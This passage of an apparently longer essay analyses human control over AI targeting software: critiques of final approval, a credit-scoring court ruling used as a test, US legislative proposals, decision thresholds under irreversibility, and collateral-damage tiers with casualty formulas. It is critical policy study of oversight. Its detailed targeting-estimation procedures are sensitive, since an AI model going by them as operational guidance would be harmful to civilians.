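Elise Annett and James Giordano, two researchers at the US National Defense University, think that approval at the end of the process is the wrong place to look for control. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in May 2026, they describe the standard answer, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, as "as obvious as it is wrong". Their argument can be laid out like this:

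1. An approval controls an outcome only to the extent that the approver can still change it. (They leave this premise unstated.)
2. By the time software asks a person to approve a strike, earlier automated steps have positioned forces and prioritized targets, which limits what that person can still choose.
3. No person decided those earlier steps.
4. So a person who gives only the final approval controls too little of the outcome.
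5. Human approval of every earlier step would sacrifice the speed and scope that make the software attractive.
6. So people should exercise their control beforehand, by building the commander's intent into the software.

The second premise is plausible, and it is more worrying when forces have physically moved. If an automated plan has already sent the only free drone to another coast, looking first is impossible as well as missing from the options on screen.

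The third premise is less secure. According to public accounts of Maven, people confirm detections and move the cards along the board, so they take part in at least some of the earlier steps. But a person can take part without making the decision, just as the administrator raised the cut-off without deciding anything about the shed.

The fourth step proves less than the title "too late" suggests. An approver who recognizes a school on her screen and refuses to bomb it has controlled the outcome that mattered most. Final approval can catch a bad option if the approver has the time and information to recognize it, but it can't supply a good option that is missing. Annett and Giordano have shown that final approval is not enough, which is a weaker and more believable claim than that it is useless.

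The sixth premise does not follow from the fifth, because people can approve more than the last step without approving everything. A headquarters could require its commander to approve the cut-off and the scoring formula. It could also require every list to include at least one option other than an attack, or have an analyst carefully review a few discarded items each day. None of these measures would make the software pause to wait for a person.

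Annett and Giordano propose a more ambitious scheme called Synthesized Command and Control. They treat the behaviour of an autonomous system as a spectrum, A(ƒ), sorted by how fast its components change. The slow components include the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives, and the fast ones are reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(ƒ), then strengthens or weakens each component according to the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the situation, much as a stereo equalizer turns up the bass and turns down the treble. The result, S(ƒ), is what the system actually does. Annett and Giordano are also working on a version that uses fuzzy logic, a mathematics of degrees, so that person and machine can share authority in varying proportions.

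One clear merit of the proposal is that it extends command responsibility to how the system is configured, so the cut-off of 65 would have been a commander's decision. The proposal resembles Wood's view that people control an autonomous weapon mainly when they set its rules.

But the scheme assumes that somebody can translate intent into weights well, which is the hard part. In the example, a commander had said that speed mattered, and an engineer encoded this as a penalty of two points an hour. The penalty then shaped every list as designed, including the one that left out the drone. Encoding intent early gives a commander control only if she can see its effect in the case at hand, which again requires a well-informed person at the end. The frequency analogy is also hard to apply. A late report of children at a target is fast-changing information, so the weighting would have to amplify it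 while damping many other fast-changing signals. Annett and Giordano write that the weighting depends on context, but they do not explain how it would separate the warning about children from the other signals, and they report no trial.

### Human staffs have always filtered

Commanders have never seen every option, because their staffs have always dropped reports, ranked targets and written summaries. A staff that wants a particular plan approved can even present it between two absurd ones. If filtering were enough to destroy control, no general would ever have had control, and the concept couldn't distinguish good arrangements from bad ones. This objection defeats the view that filtering itself is the fault, so a defender of "too late" has to show that software filters in a worse way than staffs do.

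In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, contrasts conventional planning with planning by software. Conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with a wide range of expertise. Software may include the same factors, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its result.

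The number of people also matters because planners apply different standards, partly without realizing it, so a report that one sergeant would drop may get past another. A software cut-off of 65 applies to every option in every headquarters running the same version, so all of them lose the same kind of option at the same time. A commander can also ask a human staff what it left out, and a planner who is uneasy about a target can tell her without being asked. The small cells that now do the work of thousands have fewer people who could answer that question or raise such a concern.

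Software can store every discarded option with its score, an advantage its critics tend to overlook. An analyst can then rerun yesterday's list in seconds with a cut-off of 60, but nobody can rerun a staff meeting. A software filter could therefore be easier to inspect than any human one, if the force keeps the discards and assigns somebody to read them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for logs and human-readable records of a model's reasoning, and for operators to review carefully each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. Logs that included the discards would help more with the present problem than these reviews, because reviewing the generated targets doesn't show operators the ones the software left out.

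So the difference comes partly from the technology, because a learned model's reasons can be hard to recover, and partly from how an organization chooses to use it, which is easier to fix.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

European courts have already heard a case in which a company said it only gave advice. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to banks. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave a bank a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

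Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision when the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judges relied on the referring German court's finding that the bank refused the loan almost every time a consumer's score was too low.

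They also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it did not have the information. The shed case could have the same gap, between an engineer who knows the software and a commander who gives the order.

The regulation does not govern the conduct of war, so the ruling is useful here only as a test. Under that test, what people do with a score matters much more than who signs at the end. A headquarters could apply it by counting how often approvers departed from the last thousand recommendations. If they almost never did, the software's output may well have been the decision.

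A high rate of agreement can also occur when officers check every card thoroughly and the software is good. Interpreting the rate therefore requires evidence of what the approvers looked at before they agreed.

This doubt disappears for items below a threshold. A lender turns away any loan applicant who scores below the line. In the same way, no commander considers an option below the software's cut-off, so commanders necessarily follow the software on such options close to 100 percent of the time. Under the SCHUFA test, the clearest automated decisions in a headquarters are therefore those that exclude options.

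The comparison ends at the legal consequences. European law forbids decisions of this kind unless an exception applies. Even under the main exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result, which no one in the shed can do before the missile arrives.

### Weapons are covered, recommendations mostly are not

Military rules on autonomy focus on weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or gives commanders ranked courses of action. They attribute this omission to a flawed assumption that such software preserves human judgment because it shapes the use of force but does not carry it out.

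The directive does cover some of the same functions when they are built into a weapon. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds possible targets, points them out to an operator or ranks them by priority, as long as the operator still selects what to engage. So the directive applies if a launcher's own software ranks the targets, but on Rosen and Anderson-Samways's reading, it doesn't cover the ranking if a headquarters platform produces it and an officer sends the coordinates to the launcher, even though the influence on the officer could be the same.

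The Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons have a similar boundary. The working text of the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons describes a system that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. A decision support system whose recommendations need a commander's approval does not fit that description, because she intervenes before the engagement. In 2023, states gave the negotiators a mandate to develop, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument in time for a review conference in November 2026. Complete success would only have given states a basis for negotiation, and an instrument built on the working text's description would not cover the commander's ranked list.

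Congress may go further. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the subcommittee text of May 2026, would give the Pentagon one year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies so that they also cover AI software intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The examples in the text are operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendation, which together describe most of what Maven does. Clark called this a "big change". JED (2026), a trade journal on electronic warfare, listed the section in the bill that the full committee approved in June.

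This comes closer than any of the other rules to the idea behind SCHUFA, but two details of the wording weaken it. First, the section covers systems *intended* to influence such decisions, while the European judges asked how the bank used the score in practice. If an analyst condenses reports on a shed with a general chatbot that the Pentagon bought for office work, the chatbot might influence a strike without anyone intending it to. Second, the Pentagon would have to sort systems into categories by factors that include "human involvement". If a system gets lighter treatment because a commander signs at the end, the new policy will repeat the presumption it was supposed to correct.

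The House Armed Services Committee text lists eight requirements for the policy, including rules for approval and oversight, means for operators to intervene and override, audit trails, and testing in proportion to the risk. None mentions discarded options or the settings that discard them, though the Pentagon could write the audit rules to cover both. The text also calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models or data, but does not define a material change. A five-point change to a cut-off might well not qualify. The neighbouring section 1512 sets a goal of getting new AI systems onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of public release, so the models that help write the summaries could change several times a year.

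Some of this reflects a worry about over-regulation. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight". But he expects the challenge will be loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would need human supervision, ways to intervene or terminate, fail-safes for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also ban AI decisions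 to launch nuclear weapons. The committee had never tried to regulate this area before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

It is unclear from public descriptions of the Senate draft whether these duties apply to software that only recommends. Most of the language follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, whose long title refers to "autonomous weapon systems and artificial intelligence capabilities". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* also describes a review process for both autonomous systems and AI. Those phrases suggest that decision support might be covered. But the committee also drew on a bill by Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems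 Act of 2026* (2026), whose title mentions only autonomous weapon systems. Fail-safes and termination controls also make most sense for machines that act on their own. The duty to record target-selection logic would suit Maven very well, if it applies. The House wording is much clearer on this point, and the final law would be better if it kept that wording.

At the start of December 2026, there was no final law. A Senate vote to begin debate on its version of the defence policy bill failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, and the House passed its own version on 22 July, 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a common text, and rated its future as uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters that he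 expected the policy bill and the defence spending bill to be resolved together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. But the two chambers had not yet agreed on spending totals, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported shortly before a shutdown deadline of 11 December.

If the bill fails before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. If it passes with section 1513 intact, the Pentagon will have a year to write the new policy, and the section does not require it to suspend any operation or programme in the meantime.

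## What makes an action irreversible, and what that demands of the approver

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its main harm or compensate for it afterwards. An administrator who regrets raising a cut-off to 65 can lower it again the same day. If a commander regrets a strike on a fishing cooperative's shed, the army can pay for the roof and the trucks, but the strike is still irreversible because the army can do nothing for the people it killed.

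### Severity, cost and the point of no recall

Severe harm is not always irreversible. A navy that wrongly blockades a port for a month may hurt thousands of people, but it can lift the blockade and pay for most of the losses. A soldier who shoots a shepherd's dog causes much less harm, but nobody can undo it.

An action's cost is also separate from whether it can be reversed. A destroyed bridge can be rebuilt, though it may take three years and $200 million. A rifle bullet is cheap, but the death it causes is permanent. Economists use "irreversible" more broadly. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, counts any decision as irreversible if it commits resources that nobody can recover. By that standard every missile launch is irreversible, even one at an empty field, because the missile can't be recovered.

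The point of no recall is the moment after which nobody can withdraw an order. It differs from irreversibility, which depends on whether the harm can be undone. A pilot can't call back falling leaflets, for example, but they do no harm. Engineers can dig up a mine the morning after they lay it, but if it has already killed someone, removing it doesn't undo that harm.

New information can change the approver's decision only while the weapon can still be recalled, and she can often choose how long that is. If a bomber needs 50 minutes to reach the shed, she can send it now, have an analyst check the shed in the meantime, and call the aircraft back any time before it releases its bombs. If she uses a ship's missile instead, the check has to be finished before launch.

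### Repositioning, escalation and killing

Irreversibility comes in degrees. The OECD's example is a primary forest cleared for farming, which may grow back as a secondary forest that looks much the same but has a different ecology.

Repositioning forces is usually near the reversible end. A drone sent to the wrong coast can fly back, though it will have used some fuel and missed whatever it could have seen elsewhere. Killing is at the irreversible end. Escalation is harder to place because whether it can be undone depends partly on the enemy. A strike on an unmanned radar station may destroy only equipment, but if the enemy responds by sinking a ship, a ceasefire won't bring back the sailors who died.

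Escalation may also destroy the evidence about whether it was justified. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) give the example of a pre-emptive strike based on an AI system's interpretation of enemy troop movements. They consider such an interpretation nearly impossible to falsify. If the enemy fights back, it would have done so whether or not it had been planning to attack.

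### How sure the approver has to be

Suppose a strike brings a benefit *B* if the target is what the card claims, and does harm *H* if it is not. If the probability that the card is right is *p*, the expected value of striking is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. Not striking counts as zero. The strike is therefore worth making only if

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The threshold is 0.9 if the harm of a mistake is nine times the benefit of a success, and 0.5 if the two are equal.

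The military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019) published an inequality of the same form in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*. They compare the value of the desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, with the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by its probability. They split the probability of success into the probabilities that the attacker has identified the target correctly, that the weapon will destroy it, and that its destruction will have the effect the commander wanted. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy a right or a wrong target, and destruction always has the desired effect, their inequality reduces to the one above. If destroying the shed would protect the convoy only half as well as planned, perhaps because the enemy has other missiles, *B* is halved and the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.95.

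Retaliation also raises the threshold. If the enemy's reply does harm *R* whether or not the target was correct, *p* has to exceed (*H* + *R*) / (*H* + *B*). With *H* at nine and *B* at one, the threshold is 0.95 if *R* is half of *B*. If *R* equals *B*, the threshold is 1, so no amount of certainty about the target would justify the strike.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically, since nobody can measure the value of an attack's effect, and they decline to name a threshold. The 0.9 is also only an illustration. The formula is useful mainly because an approver who uses it must state how bad a mistake would be before deciding how sure she needs to be.

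Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, presumes people are civilians when there is doubt. The United States is not a party to it, but the Pentagon's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. The manual still allows attacks despite some doubt if commanders act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), Schmitt argues that a more valuable target justifies more uncertainty, as the formula also implies.

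Taken alone, the formula would let a commander bomb a house that is 90 percent likely to be a family's home if *B* is nine times *H*, because the threshold falls to 0.1. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rules this out with a minimum that no benefit can override: a soldier may not intentionally kill someone unless he reasonably believes that the person is a combatant. Above that minimum, Haque lets the required certainty vary with the costs of error, but he gives extra weight to wrongful killing because he thinks killing is morally worse than letting die.

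*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces the minimum with a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the target is more likely than not to be lawful. It argues that the extra weight above that standard counts the same consideration twice. Schmitt and Schauss also reject the extra weight, because it comes from outside the law, but they agree that speculation can never justify an attack. All of these views therefore include some minimum, and the formula should apply only above it.

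### What waiting is worth

The threshold leaves out time, as if the commander had to strike immediately or not at all, but a commander can often wait and find out more. Two 1974 papers worked out the value of being able to wait, one by Claude Henry and the other Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

The standard example is a forest that a planner can clear now or later. In the OECD's version, keeping the forest yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary, while clearing it later yields 140 in either case. A planner who waits learns which forest she has and takes the 320 or the 140. One who clears it at once gives up the 320 before learning whether the forest is valuable. Economists call the gain from keeping the choice open the quasi-option value. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the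 Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's result in a laboratory, where subjects who expected more information took less irreversible positions. Those subjects were making investment choices, however, so the experiment is weak evidence about officers deciding whether to strike a target.

For the shed, let *B* be 1 and *H* be 9, and suppose the commander is 92 percent sure. That is above the threshold of 0.9, and striking now is worth 0.92 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20. Now suppose she can first order a conclusive check. If it confirms the target, she strikes and gains 1. If it doesn't, she holds fire and loses nothing. If the target could not be lost during the check, waiting would be worth 0.92, more than four times as much as striking now.

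If a real target has a chance *q* of getting away in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.92 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 0.20 as long as *q* is below about 78 percent. In general, waiting is better if *q* is less than (1 − *p*)*H* / (*pB*).

| Probability that the target is correct | Value of striking now | Waiting is better if the chance of losing the target is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 100% |
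| 0.92 | 0.20 | 78% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9% |

A commander who is barely over the certainty threshold for striking should nearly always wait, and one who is almost certain should wait only if the target is unlikely to move. Waiting to check also helps below the threshold. A commander who is 60 percent certain is not permitted to strike, but a check would give her a 60 percent chance of being able to strike in good conscience.

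The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- *B* and *H* are on one scale, and the commander cares only about the average result.
- The check is conclusive, costs nothing and arrives before the point of no recall.
- A delayed strike brings the full benefit unless the target escapes, and an escaped target costs only that benefit.
- The 92 percent is accurate.

Waiting can still be better with a weaker check, but only if the risk of losing the target is lower. Suppose the check exposes only half of the wrong targets and never rejects a right one. The commander still has a 4 percent chance of hitting a wrong target, which lowers the expected value of waiting by 0.04 × 9 = 0.36, to 0.92 × (1 − *q*) − 0.36. This exceeds 0.20 if *q* is below about 39 percent.

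An inflated probability does more damage. If the true figure is 85 percent, the strike that seemed worth 0.20 is worth −0.50. Past airstrikes give reason to worry about this. Just Security, a law and policy forum, cites the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one in five of the strikes killed civilians, over 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead were near a real target, so the figure does not directly measure misidentification, but Khan and Gopal attributed many of the deaths to flawed or outdated intelligence.

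The commander must also be able to learn without striking. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) contrasts a forest, whose worth biologists can establish while it stands, with an offshore oil field, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is any oil. If only the irreversible act can produce the information, the case for acting gets stronger. In the case of the shed, a drone can find out what is inside by watching. A missile strike would also have revealed the contents, since stored missiles cause secondary explosions and stored fish do not, but too late to help the fishermen.

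An irreversible action can therefore still be justified. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of acting, which one still weighs against the costs as usual. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the corresponding rule for firms, which should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

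### Delay can kill too

A planner deciding what to do with a forest is not under attack while she decides, but in war an enemy may attack during the delay. Soldiers may die while an approver checks a recommendation, just as fishermen may die if nobody checks it, and both losses are permanent. The OECD recognizes the same problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but neither can the chance to prevent warming that happens during a delay. When acting and waiting both have irreversible consequences, irreversibility alone is not enough to decide between them.

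A patrol is taking fire from one of two farmhouses, and its commander is 80 percent sure which. Striking the right one would save three soldiers on average, but striking the wrong one would kill a family of four. If every life counts equally, the threshold for striking is 4/7, or 0.57, and striking now is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 lives. A drone could identify the right farmhouse in ten minutes. By the same formula as before, she should wait only if the delay would lose less than a third of the benefit, which is one soldier, so in a heavy firefight she should strike now.

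If killing a civilian counts twice as heavily as failing to save a soldier, *H* becomes 8, and she should wait even if up to two soldiers would die as a result. Haque's asymmetry supports such a weighting. *Deontological Distinction in War* would give that asymmetry little weight here, because soldiers owe special duties to one another. In this example, the philosophical dispute changes the number of soldiers' deaths she should accept by one, and the arithmetic can't resolve it.

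Schmitt and Schauss quote the UK's manual, which holds that the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the soldiers under her command. That is a defensible reason to act sooner, but a poor reason to stop looking for alternatives. If the patrol could save two of the three soldiers by withdrawing behind smoke, the strike would save only one more. The threshold would then rise to 0.8, so at 80 percent certainty the strike would have an expected value of zero.

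With **incoming missiles**, waiting is hardly possible. A captain with 90 seconds to impact can't order a check that takes ten minutes. Over an empty sea he doesn't need one, because a false alarm costs him an interceptor and a miss could cost him the ship. But suppose airliners use the same corridor. If a hit on the ship would kill 50 sailors on average and the radar track might be a plane with 150 people on board, the threshold is 0.75. At 60 percent, the captain should hold fire even though a missile is the likelier explanation. Urgency removes the option of waiting, but the threshold stays where it was. Nor does it excuse hitting the launch site in the same 90 seconds, since that would not stop the missile already in the air. (Nuclear launch on warning is the extreme case of that temptation.)

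In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, management professor Michael Santoro argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable when the stakes are highest, because the operator is stressed, rushed and no better informed than the machine. He gives the example of a report that links a threat to a white van, which leaves soldiers to decide what to do about every white van they see. He thinks doctrine and the rules of engagement should specify in advance how many missed threats to accept for each wrongful strike.

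He is right about the trade-off. A commander should not be making up *H* and *B* while several hundred cards are waiting. But the gain from waiting comes from new information, and Santoro's argument is about an operator who has none. A policy written in advance can also specify when to stop and look for more information.

### When inaction should be the default

One meaning of "do nothing by default" is that nobody strikes unless the evidence passes the threshold. This rule should hold everywhere, including on a ship's bridge, because a deadline does not improve the evidence. If time runs out and the evidence is still below the threshold, or the approver hasn't answered, the request should lapse.

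The other meaning is that nobody strikes *yet*, even above the threshold. This default holds when a mistake would be irreversible, a check that doesn't require striking could change the decision, and the delay would probably do less harm than the mistakes it prevents. Most fixed targets meet these conditions unless someone is firing from them. The default fails when the check would come too late or people would die waiting for it. It also fails when there is nothing to learn, because postponing the decision then gains nothing (Fisher 1997, *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*).

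A scheme that sends strikes to a more senior approver as the expected harm rises accounts for *H* but can easily leave out whether the decision could wait. The shed had been in the database for six years, the convoy was 24 hours away, and watching by drone would have taken eight of those hours. Even at 95 percent certainty, the commander should have sent the drone unless there was about an even chance of losing the missiles while it watched.

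## Who may approve what: tiered authorization as written

Most armed forces use tiered authorization, which divides approval of decisions to strike or wait among different people or levels. Each tier has its own task and its own power to stop the action. A force can define the tiers in four ways, and most real schemes combine at least two.

| Principle | What moves a case to a higher tier | Who sets the trigger |
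|---|---|---|
| Function | Nothing: every case passes through each stage in turn, and any stage can stop it | The authors of doctrine |
| Expected civilian harm | An estimate of civilian casualties above a set number | Senior commanders or political leaders, in the rules of engagement |
| Machine autonomy | Software doing more of the work by itself | Designers and commanders, in the proposal discussed below |
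| Stakes and reversibility | An action that could do harm nobody can undo | The commander, at least in principle |

The principles can conflict in the same case. Software that only ranks targets has little autonomy, even if the strike it recommends would kill 50 people. A gun that shoots down drones by itself over an empty sea is highly autonomous but endangers almost nobody.

American doctrine combines the first two principles. Every target goes through the same stages, and the expected harm then determines how senior the approver must be.

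### The stages that every target passes through

The Joint Targeting School, which trains American targeting staff, teaches the targeting cycle in six phases. Unlike the four-phase version described earlier, this one separates target development, weapons analysis and the commander's decision into three phases.

To develop a target, the staff establish what a place is, what it does for the enemy and which parts of it matter. They then vet the intelligence and validate the target. Validation does not protect against an error in vetting. If vetting wrongly confirms that a fishing cooperative's shed is a missile store, the staff can follow every validation step correctly and still approve the shed as a target.

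Two lists limit what the staff may propose. The no-strike list names protected places such as hospitals, schools and mosques, and the regional commander approves it. The restricted target list names valid targets that the force may attack only under certain conditions, such as after dark or with a higher headquarters' consent. A place may be missing from both lists only because nobody has added it, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) also requires analysts to search images of the area for protected objects missing from the no-strike list.

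The rule on the age of those images has weakened. The first edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), barred images more than 90 days old, or more than 180 days old if nothing suggested the area had changed. Since 2015, an analyst without images from the last 90 days has only had to tell the commander about the added risk. The rule covers only images, so it did not apply to the shed's database entry, which was six years old.

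A lawyer advises on all of this, and the commander decides.

### Five levels of collateral damage estimation

The next step determines who may approve the strike. An analyst draws a circle around the target, with a radius equal to the greatest distance at which the weapon could do unacceptable harm, and looks for civilians or civilian buildings inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where restrictions on the weapon shrink the circle.

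1. The first level uses one radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory.
2. The second assumes a precision-guided weapon.
3. The third assumes a particular warhead and fuse.
4. The fourth usually requires the warhead to explode underground or inside the target, and takes into account how solidly the neighbouring buildings are built.
5. The fifth counts the people who would be hurt.

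The definition of "unacceptable" depends on the level. At the first three levels, the circle ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth, it ends where the blast would do less than 1 percent structural damage to a building. Only the fifth level can produce a final estimate of "high".

Each further level also limits how the attacker can strike. A strike that passes at the first level has no tactical restrictions, while one that passes only at the fourth requires a specific warhead with a delayed fuse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a balance between the risks to civilians, to the mission and to the force's own personnel.

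### The shed on the casualty worksheet

The Pentagon does not publish the radii, so the distances and population densities here are invented, but the formula is real. A net-mending workshop stands 15 metres from the shed, and an apartment building begins 48 metres away. Even at the fourth level the radius is 60 metres, so both buildings are at least partly inside the circle and the analyst has to count people:

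casualties = (floor area inside the circle ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

With a buried warhead, the factor is 1 for a building that reaches into the inner half of the circle and 0.25 for one that only touches the outer half.

| Building | Floor area inside the circle (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Factor | Casualties, day / night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
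| Workshop | 2,000 | 3 / 0 | 1 | 6 / 0 |
| Apartments | 4,000 | 2 / 5 | 0.25 | 2 / 5 |
| Total | | | | 8 / 5 |

The analyst compares the totals with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number in the rules of engagement. With a cut-off of 5, the commander may approve the strike herself, but only at night. With a cut-off of 20, she may approve it at any hour. With a cut-off of zero, the estimate is "high", and the defense secretary or the president must approve the strike unless they have delegated that authority.

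Neither total includes anyone in the shed. The method counts civilians inside a target only if the enemy is using them as human shields or the building is "dual-use", meaning used by both civilians and the enemy. If an analyst had recorded the shed as both a missile store and a fishing business, everyone in it would have counted at a factor of 1. At three people per 1,000 square feet, the 4,000-square-foot shed would have added 12 casualties, raising the night total from 5 to 17 and sending the decision to Washington. If the boats land their catch before dawn, the "night only" restriction could also mean that the bomb hits when the shed is fullest.

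The worksheet therefore measures the harm to bystanders if the card is right, but omits the *H* of the earlier calculation, which was the harm if the card is wrong. This gap is serious because the Joint Chiefs of Staff report that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The analysis starts with positive identification and cannot proceed without it, but the estimating analyst only confirms that somebody else has made the identification.

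The method also leaves out people passing by, weapons that malfunction and secondary explosions. Secondary explosions matter for a building that supposedly stores missiles. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in a house in Mosul set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died, according to the Pentagon's account in Defense Daily. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

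### A cut-off sets the limits of delegation

Engagement authority is the delegated power to order an attack on a target. A casualty cut-off limits this power, so an officer can approve strikes up to the cut-off but must ask a superior to approve any strike above it.

The military adopted the cut-off to get permission to strike faster, if Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, remembers correctly, though human rights advocates now defend it as a protection for civilians. He told Defense Daily that on the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. The air commander wanted to fire, but a lawyer in Florida objected that the four people with Omar might be civilians, and Omar drove away. A few months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. A commander with a limit of six who saw four bystanders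 could then tell the lawyer to stand down.

The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. For much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, though Gersten recalls a value of 30 for Osama bin Laden. Varying the number with the target's importance makes some sense, because the law compares civilian harm with military advantage. But a cut-off cannot replace that comparison, since a strike below it may still be excessive and therefore unlawful, and one above it may be lawful. David Deptula, the retired general quoted earlier, objects that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

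A higher tier protects people only if the officials in it sometimes refuse. Gersten, who helped run the campaign against the Islamic State, occasionally woke the head of Central Command, General Lloyd Austin, to ask for a limit of 15. Gersten said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do as he saw best. In the SCHUFA case, the court asked how heavily the bank relied on the score, and by that test the decision had stayed with Gersten. He may have asked only when the case was strong, and having to wake a four-star general probably discouraged weak requests. But the rules gave the decision to Austin, and these calls sound more like notifications.

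The military removed the cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that they had been neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, disagreed and said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs meant less harm to civilians. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the cut-offs because they made people discuss acceptable losses before a campaign began.

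The current edition of the instruction is classified, so the public can no longer tell how high a casualty estimate must be to send a strike to a higher commander. Analysts still learn to produce the estimate, as the Joint Targeting School (2026) lists the casualty worksheet among its course materials.

Urgency also lowers the tier. When a target is about to escape, a forward observer or the aircrew may make a "field" estimate, usually by voice over the radio. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase risk, and they advise commanders to ensure that someone in the approval chain is a certified analyst. Tank guns and most aircraft cannon need no formal estimate, because their danger comes from where the rounds land rather than from a large explosion. The choice of weapon can therefore remove the step that would have sent the decision to a higher authority, though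 the law of war still applies.

### Israel after 7 October 2023: same tiers, new numbers

A force can change who approves a strike without altering its chain of command. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) describes an example from Israel's air campaign in Gaza. According to Reuters' summary of the findings, *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024), the military gave mid-ranking officers the authority to strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians risked being killed, immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Officers could now order attacks on junior fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, rather than only when the fighters were outside and alone. In earlier wars with Hamas, according to The Jerusalem Post, the air force could strike only if it expected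 no civilian casualties.

In the shed example, if the order sets a cut-off of zero, a strike with an estimate of 8 goes to a very senior commander. If the order sets a cut-off of 20, a mid-ranking officer can approve the strike at noon, and could do so even with 12 fishermen added to the night total. The building, the estimate and the chain of command are the same in both cases.

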